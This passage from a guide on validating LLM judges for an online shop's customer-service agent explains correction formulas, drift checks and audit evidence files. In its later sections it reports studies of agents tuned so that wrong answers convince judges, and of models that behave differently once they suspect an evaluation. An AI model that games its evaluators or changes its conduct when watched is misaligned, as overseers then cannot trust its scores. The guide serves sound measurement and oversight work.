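The correction formula is more useful when the labels come from a set with a different failure rate, such as a balanced reference set or an earlier month's sample. Suppose 5% of February's replies were failures and the rate doubles to 10% in March. The judge's error rates stay the same, so it now flags 18.1% of replies. If the shop has only the 1,000 labels from February, the results are:

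| Method | Estimate for March (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 10% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | About 9% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | About 6% |
| February's human labels alone | 5% |

The tuned method does badly because it gives heavy weight to the human result, which is out of date. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the correction formula stayed unbiased when the failure rate differed between the labelled and scored cases, but plain prediction-powered inference did not.

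A correction based on few labels can also make a comparison less accurate. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge to rank six models, the raw scores produced the right order in 86% of trials and the corrected scores in 46%. With four times as many labels, the corrected scores produced the right order in 75% of trials. The raw scores' rate fell to 61% because the larger labelled set left fewer cases for the judge to score.

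Software is available for all of these methods. Lee and colleagues published code, as did Chen and colleagues, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a toolkit for small samples.

### Error rates borrowed from another agent

The calculations above apply error rates from Galileo's test to the shop's agent. That is convenient, because the shop needs no labels of its own, but it works only if the judge makes the same errors on both. If the judge's true rates on the shop's agent are $s_A$ and $c_A$, and the shop uses $s_B$ and $c_B$ from elsewhere, the corrected rate is wrong by

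$$\frac{\pi(s_A-s_B)-(1-\pi)(c_A-c_B)}{s_B+c_B-1}.$$

Suppose 8% of the shop's replies are failures, and the judge's specificity on the shop's replies is 93% rather than the published 89.8%. The judge flags 13.6% of replies, and the formula corrects this to 4.3%, just over half the true rate. The corrected rate is too low even though the judge performs better than in the published test. Lower sensitivity can have a similar effect. If the judge catches only 60% of the shop's failures and its specificity matches the published figure, the corrected rate is 5.0%. The margin of error covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for either difference from the published test.

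*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two models that answered multiple-choice questions. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5 7B and used them to correct the scores of Gemma 3 12B, as a company might when it replaces one model with another.

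Gemma answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected estimate was 24.4%, with an interval from 0% to 44.4%. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and the formula counted the extra rejections as wrong answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind and the corrected scores put it 33 points behind, so the correction increased the error.

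Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed most of the false confidence, but the interval for the difference between the models then ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference with each model's own labels gave the correct direction but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true 4.8.

Fiedler recommends comparing Youden's J (*s* + *c* − 1) between the two models before using the same error rates for both. In biology, J clearly differed between the models for both judges. In mathematics, the difference could have been due to chance, yet borrowed error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead. So finding no clear difference in J isn't enough to justify borrowing error rates, especially when the result is close.

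A judge's error rates may differ even between sets of cases handled by the same agent. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) took a judge's error rates from a full test set and applied them to easier subsets. Of 35 corrected accuracy scores, 30 were above 100%, and for 28 of those the entire confidence interval was too. If the shop wants separate failure rates for refunds and delivery questions, it should measure the judge's error rates separately on each.

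### Judges that pass too much

*Beyond Consensus*, the study in which 14 judges all missed the same quarter of the failures, found that most judges were too lenient. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then judged one another's feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

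A judge with a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 96% would flag 5.6% of items when 7.5% are failures. If the failure rate doubled to 15%, the judge would flag only 7.2%, so a company watching the raw score could easily miss the change.

*Beyond Consensus* first tries voting. The researchers measured each method by its largest error across the six labelled models:

| Method | Largest error (percentage points) |
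|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any 4 of 14 judges, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression, with five labelled models | 1.2 |

Much of the majority vote's error came from the 9.7% of verdicts that were absent or unreadable. These missing verdicts hardly affected the veto rule, which marks an item as invalid when at least four judges reject it.

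But the veto rule catches only 30.9% of failures. Its estimate of the failure rate is close because the missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel. In 1,000 items with 75 failures, it would miss about 52 and wrongly flag about 42, giving a rate of 6.5% instead of 7.5%. It may be adequate for estimating a rate similar to those in the study, but it is a poor way to find individual failures. A company would also need labelled cases to choose the number of votes, as the researchers did.

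The regression applies the correction formula's equation to every judge-model pair at once. It searches for the failure rates and judge error rates that best reproduce all 196 flagged shares, and penalises estimates that conflict with the human labels. Without any labels, its largest error averaged 15.8 points. Labels for one model made it about as accurate as the veto rule, and labels for five reduced the error on the sixth to 1.2 points. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project's web page, estimates that the labelling for five models takes about 200 hours.

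The method could suit a company that runs many agents and already has labels for several. But it assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every agent, and Fiedler's biology results show how badly that assumption can fail. A company should therefore test the regression by leaving out each labelled agent in turn, as the researchers did.

### When correction is hopeless

The correction formula divides by *s* + *c* − 1, so it becomes useless as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches one. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70% flags 30% of replies whatever the agent's true failure rate, so its scores contain no information about that rate, however many are collected.

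Judges can be useless in practice well before that point. The margins below assume a true failure rate of 5%, 10,000 scored replies and 500 labels of each kind:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | *s* + *c* − 1 | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.90 | ±2.1 |
| 89.2% | 89.8% | 0.79 | ±3.3 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.40 | ±9.8 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.20 | ±21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No estimate possible |
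| 50% | 99% | 0.49 | ±1.9 |

The last judge misses half the failures but has the smallest margin, because it raises so few false alarms. When failures are rare, specificity matters more than sensitivity for estimating the rate. That judge would still be a bad choice for blocking unsupported replies before customers see them.

In Fiedler's results for law questions, Qwen answered 31% correctly, but the judge, Mistral Large, gave it a raw score of 70%. The judge was so weak (*s* + *c* − 1 was only 0.18) that the correction formula gave 22%, with an interval from 0% to 50%. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave 36%, with an interval from 28% to 43%, because it relied mostly on the human labels. A company with such a judge should rewrite its rubric, change the judge or report results from human labels alone.

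### What to report with the rate

Fiedler gives a seven-item checklist for reporting a judge's results:

1. State what the figure estimates, whether it is raw or corrected, and which correction was used.
2. Say whether it describes one model or compares two.
3. Give the number of human labels and say which model's outputs people labelled.
4. Give a confidence interval and list the sources of uncertainty it includes.
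5. Report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *s* + *c* − 1, each with an interval.
6. For a comparison, report the difference in *s* + *c* − 1 between the models, with an interval.
7. If these figures look bad, make a weaker claim.

The last item rules out trying several methods and publishing the most favourable result. The shop should choose its method before it sees March's figures, as it does with the 5% limit.

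With the invented figures from the prediction-powered example, the shop's entry might read:

In March the judge flagged 1,415 of 10,000 randomly chosen replies. People labelled another 1,000 random replies from the same agent and month and found 50 with an unsupported statement. The judge flagged 45 of those 50 and wrongly flagged 97 of the other 950. Tuned prediction-powered inference gives an estimate of 5.0% for the share of March's replies with an unsupported statement, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 6.2%. The interval covers sampling error in the scored and labelled replies, but not mistakes by the labellers. Because it extends above 5%, these results do not establish that the true share was 5% or less.

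## Keeping the validation current and assembling the evidence file

The shop's March entry describes one judge scoring one agent's replies to one month's customers. If the judge, the agent or the customers change, the judge's error rates may change too, so March's figures may not hold in June. The shop needs a routine for noticing such changes and a file that lets an outsider check the work.

### What makes a validation lapse

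A new judge model can score the same cases quite differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models as reviewers of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient than the older one. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific critique of each. Switching to it changed 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%, though rerunning a single version changed about 45% on average. The newer Mistral didn't have this problem with code reviews, so a company can't rely on someone else's test of an upgrade.

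The company that hosts a judge may also update it without notice. Norman and colleagues therefore describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026. Editing the rubric is risky too, because a change that fixes known errors can introduce new ones on cases the judge used to get right.

A judge can also become less accurate without changing, for example if customers start asking about gift deliveries and the rubric doesn't cover them. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this "judge drift" in *PromptOps*. In their tests on online-shopping conversations, rewriting the judge's prompt in response to human feedback could restore its accuracy, but no method or schedule worked best in every case. They also had human scores for every conversation, which a real company would not have. A new agent model or tool can have a similar effect. The judge in Fiedler's test, for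 instance, rejected far more of one model's correct answers than of another's.

Sometimes the metric itself changes. The small-model version of the prompt-injection metric that Splunk took over from Galileo used to return one of five attack labels, such as "impersonation" or "obfuscation". It now returns a percentage, and Splunk tells customers whose rules relied on labels to rewrite them with numeric thresholds. If the shop blocks messages labelled "impersonation" and misses this notice, its rule may never block anything again, because a score such as 93% doesn't match the label. The dashboard would then show zero blocked messages, which could be mistaken for an absence of attacks.

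The published accuracy figures don't help customers compare the two versions. The earlier documentation gave 87% detection accuracy for the small model. The later documentation gives F1 scores for four large judge models on a different dataset, and none for the small one. After any such update, the shop should send known attacks through the whole system and check that it still blocks them.

### Tuning an agent to please the metric

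An agent's score can also rise without its work getting better. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school maths problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers had become more convincing to other judges too. When judges from three model families all had to accept an answer, they still passed 55% of the wrong ones.

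Accuracy was this low because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first. A pass rate can exceed the true success rate by at most the true failure rate, since only failures can pass wrongly. When the model could reason and was right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap was 9 to 13 percentage points. The shop's agent fails less often, so its pass rate can't be inflated as much. But if 8% of its replies were failures, wrongly passing fewer than half of them would be enough to bring the apparent failure rate under 5%.

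Zhou also produced the effect without training, by generating several answers and keeping the one the judge preferred. This is much like trying 20 prompts for an agent and keeping the highest scorer. The result may also be specific to one judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* that prompts tuned to a strict judge tended to overfit and did worse with a lenient judge than prompts tuned to a lenient judge did with a strict one.

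Changing the judge's procedure helped more than adding judges. When Zhou's judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was shown, the share of wrong answers it passed fell from 72% to 1%. The shop could have its judge write down any delivery times in the trace before comparing the reply with them. It would need to test this, because customer questions often lack the single right answer that maths problems have. The best protection is to have people label fresh replies that nobody used to tune the agent.

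### The sentinel set

The shop first holds constant everything it controls: the judge's dated model version, the full prompt, the number of polls, the threshold and the software that reads the verdicts. It then needs a sentinel set, a fixed group of human-labelled cases that the current judge rescores at regular intervals.

These cases never change, so a worse agent or different customers can't affect the result. If the verdicts shift by more than their usual variation, the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this by switching the judge from one Gemini model to another, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt, which also made the product look worse, was harder to diagnose, but the method still identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

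Suppose the shop has 200 sentinel cases and the judge agrees with the labels on 180 of them, or 90%. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{200}}\approx 0.042,$$

or about four percentage points. If the judge agrees on only 172 cases (86%) the next month, the two percentages alone can't rule out chance. But the judge scored the same cases both times, so the shop can count the verdicts that changed. If ten went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

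An unstable judge makes this comparison less sensitive. If 20 verdicts went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, the net loss would again be eight, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Scoring each case three times and taking the majority verdict reduces these random changes.

The shop should also compare the judge's agreement on failures and on good replies separately. Suppose the set contains 100 of each. A new version of the judge catches 82 failures instead of 90 but passes 98 good replies instead of 90, so overall agreement stays at 180 of 200. If 5% of the agent's replies are failures, the share that the judge flags drops from 14% to 6%, and the agent would appear to have improved greatly even though only the judge changed.

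Frequent testing creates false alarms. Li found that rerunning a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. Twelve independent monthly tests at that level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the 5% threshold by 12 for each test keeps the yearly chance under 5%. The shop would then need nine changed verdicts, all in the same direction, to signal a change, rather than six.

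A small sentinel set can also understate a change. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the judge, 12.5% of their 48 test cases moved to the other side of the cut-off, compared with 33% of a larger pool. They propose about 200 judge calls before switching judges. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the company shouldn't use it. If it ranks cases differently, the company should rescore past cases or keep the old judge. If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, adjusting the scores may be enough.

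### Fresh labels and triggers for retesting

A sentinel set can't show how the judge handles new kinds of replies, so the shop also needs fresh labels from production. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how Netflix did this for a judge that checks short explanations of why it recommends a title. During a five-week trial, at least three people reviewed each of about 300 fresh explanations a week. The sample included explanations that the judge had rejected, and gave extra weight to new titles. The system raised an alert if, on any measure,

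$$\text{judge's score}<\text{raters' mean}-2\times\text{raters' standard deviation}.$$

After an alert, the team would revise the rubric, have a person approve the new version and keep the old one in case it had to switch back. No alert occurred, so the team never tested those steps in live use. The weekly reviews did uncover recurring problems that did not show up in the agreement figures, such as explanations that met every criterion but read oddly.

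The alert threshold drops when raters disagree. This avoids penalising the judge for hard cases, but it also means that careless labelling can lower the threshold. If three raters catch 95%, 90% and 70% of the failures, a judge that catches only about 60% would not trigger an alert, so the shop should also keep its fixed minimum sensitivity.

Labelling 1,000 replies every month would cost the shop about £10,000 a month at its earlier rates. It could instead label about 330 a month and make one claim per quarter, for about £3,300 a month. Some changes can't wait for the next sample:

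| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| New judge model, or an unexplained shift on the sentinel set | Repeat all the judge's tests before relying on its scores |
| Edited rubric or judge prompt | Repeat the tests on cases nobody used for the edit, and relabel them if the definition of a failure changed |
| New agent model | Label a sample of the new agent's replies |
| New tool or type of request | Label a sample of the sessions that involve it |
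| New output format | Run known failures through the whole system |

### Checking offline scores against production

The shop also replays 300 prepared conversations through each new version of its agent. The scores from these replays are a good guide to production only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

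Models can behave worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and all six did worse in it, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models that guessed the test's purpose succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it was testing resistance to prompt injection succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because they took the warning for a planted instruction. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference.

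Other models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test saying that the test was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The result comes from a single test environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

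Since the gap can be in either direction, the shop can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin. Offline scores are still useful for comparing versions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production. But the shop's claim is about production, so its evidence has to come from labelled production replies.

### The evidence file

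The evidence file should contain enough for an auditor to repeat the calculation and challenge the choices behind it. Here is the shop's file for its first claim, with invented figures that extend the March entry:

| Item | The shop's entry for March | What an auditor should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 5% of replies contain an unsupported statement, with 95% confidence; the head of customer service approved the limit in February | A limit or unit chosen after the results came in |
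| Metric | Context adherence, rubric version 4; one unsupported statement fails the reply | A name such as "accuracy" without a definition |
| Judge and prompt | Dated model version, settings and complete prompt, including the text that the supplier's software adds | "Latest version", or only the part of the prompt that the shop wrote |
| Sampling | 10,000 random replies for the judge alone and 1,000 others for both people and the judge, including escalated sessions | Traces that someone happened to save |
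| Labels | Two refund staff worked independently, agreed on 962 of 1,000 replies (kappa 0.60) and settled the rest in a meeting; 6 of the 50 failures are debatable | Final labels with no record of disagreements |
| Error rates | The judge caught 45 of 50 failures (95% interval 78–97%) and passed 853 of 950 good replies (88–92%) | A supplier's accuracy figure in place of a local test |
| Corrected rate | 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 6.2% | The raw 14.15% presented as the failure rate, or any estimate without an interval |
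| Missing scores | 40 of the 10,000 replies got no readable verdict and count as flagged | Missing scores that count as passes |
| Blind spots | The judge often passes misstatements of the rule on sale items | An empty entry |
| Incidents | An outdated page led the agent to promise free returns to 31 customers; the metric passed all 31 replies because the page supported them | An empty entry when nobody searched the complaints |
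| People | Names and roles of the prompt's author, the labellers, the analyst and the reviewer | The prompt's author as the only labeller or reviewer |

Leaving out the six debatable replies would not be enough to support the shop's claim. The failure rate among the labelled replies would drop to 4.4%, but its interval would also extend above 5%. The judge missed the shop's requirement of more than 90% specificity. That doesn't invalidate the 5.0% estimate, which relies on March's human labels, but the shop should improve the judge before using it again.

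The second claim needs a shorter entry, with the number of refunds outside the limits, the code that counted them, and a test showing that the code catches refunds known to be wrong.

A supplier's accuracy figure can't replace the local error rates, even if it is correct. Galileo's earlier documentation gave an accuracy of 87% for its injection metric, but that figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. It can still help a buyer decide which products to test.

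AISI sets a good example of how to report blind spots. It checked its automated cheating monitor against examples that people had found. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI presents the results as lower-bound estimates. The shop can't call its raw rate a lower bound, because its judge's false alarms far outnumber the failures it misses.

The shop should also keep the labelled traces so that an auditor can relabel some of them. If the auditor checks 59 random replies marked as good and finds no mistakes, probably fewer than 5% of all the replies marked as good are mislabelled.

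### Who may do the validation

The validator can be an employee, as US guidance for banks allows, but shouldn't be the person who wrote the judge's prompt or someone whose bonus depends on the result. The validator also needs the authority to delay a release, because otherwise a bad result may not change anything.

A supplier that sells both the agent and the judge benefits from a high score. It may also have tuned the agent against that judge, and if both use models from the same family, the judge may miss the agent's typical mistakes. Kong and colleagues disclose a related problem at Netflix, where a second model checked the judge's reasoning. Both models came from the same family, so their errors may be correlated. People agreed with 98.6% of the second model's verdicts on a sample of 300, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. A company that buys both the agent and the judge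 from one supplier should draw the sample, choose the labellers and calculate the rate itself. Its contract should guarantee access to full traces and advance notice of changes to the judge.

Assurance standards mostly govern the auditor and the audit process. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars certifiers from selling management-system consultancy. Accountants who give assurance on non-financial matters often use ISAE 3000, which requires independence, suitable criteria and enough evidence for a written conclusion. None of these standards sets a minimum sensitivity for an LLM judge, so the auditor needs the shop's own written criteria.

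Illinois's audits of large frontier developers, due from 2028, won't fill this gap. An audit of the developer of the agent's underlying model wouldn't show how often the shop's agent makes unsupported statements.

### Judge scores and serious failures

An auditor has good reason to accept a validated judge's scores as part of the evidence for a failure rate. They narrowed March's margin of error slightly, and they can reveal a sudden change between human-labeled samples. The judge's errors alone don't justify rejecting its scores, because human labels contain errors too.

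When a single failure can cause serious harm, the team needs to find the failures as well as estimate their rate. Suppose ten of the month's 10,000 sessions contain a dangerous statement, such as telling a customer that a scorched kettle is safe to use. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would include about one of them. A judge with March's error rates would catch about nine but also flag about 1,000 good sessions. Reviewing every flagged session at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours and still miss one dangerous statement. A separate judge that looks only for safety advice might wrongly flag 1% of good sessions. If it caught the same nine, the review would take about 18 hours.

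The shop should therefore use judge scores to support claims about rates, but have a person decide whether each suspected serious failure is real, whether a code check, a judge or a complaint flagged it. Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged sessions, weighted toward risky requests, because some failures will escape every automatic check. The file should list each confirmed serious failure and what the shop did for the customer, even in a month when the overall rate is well below 5%.
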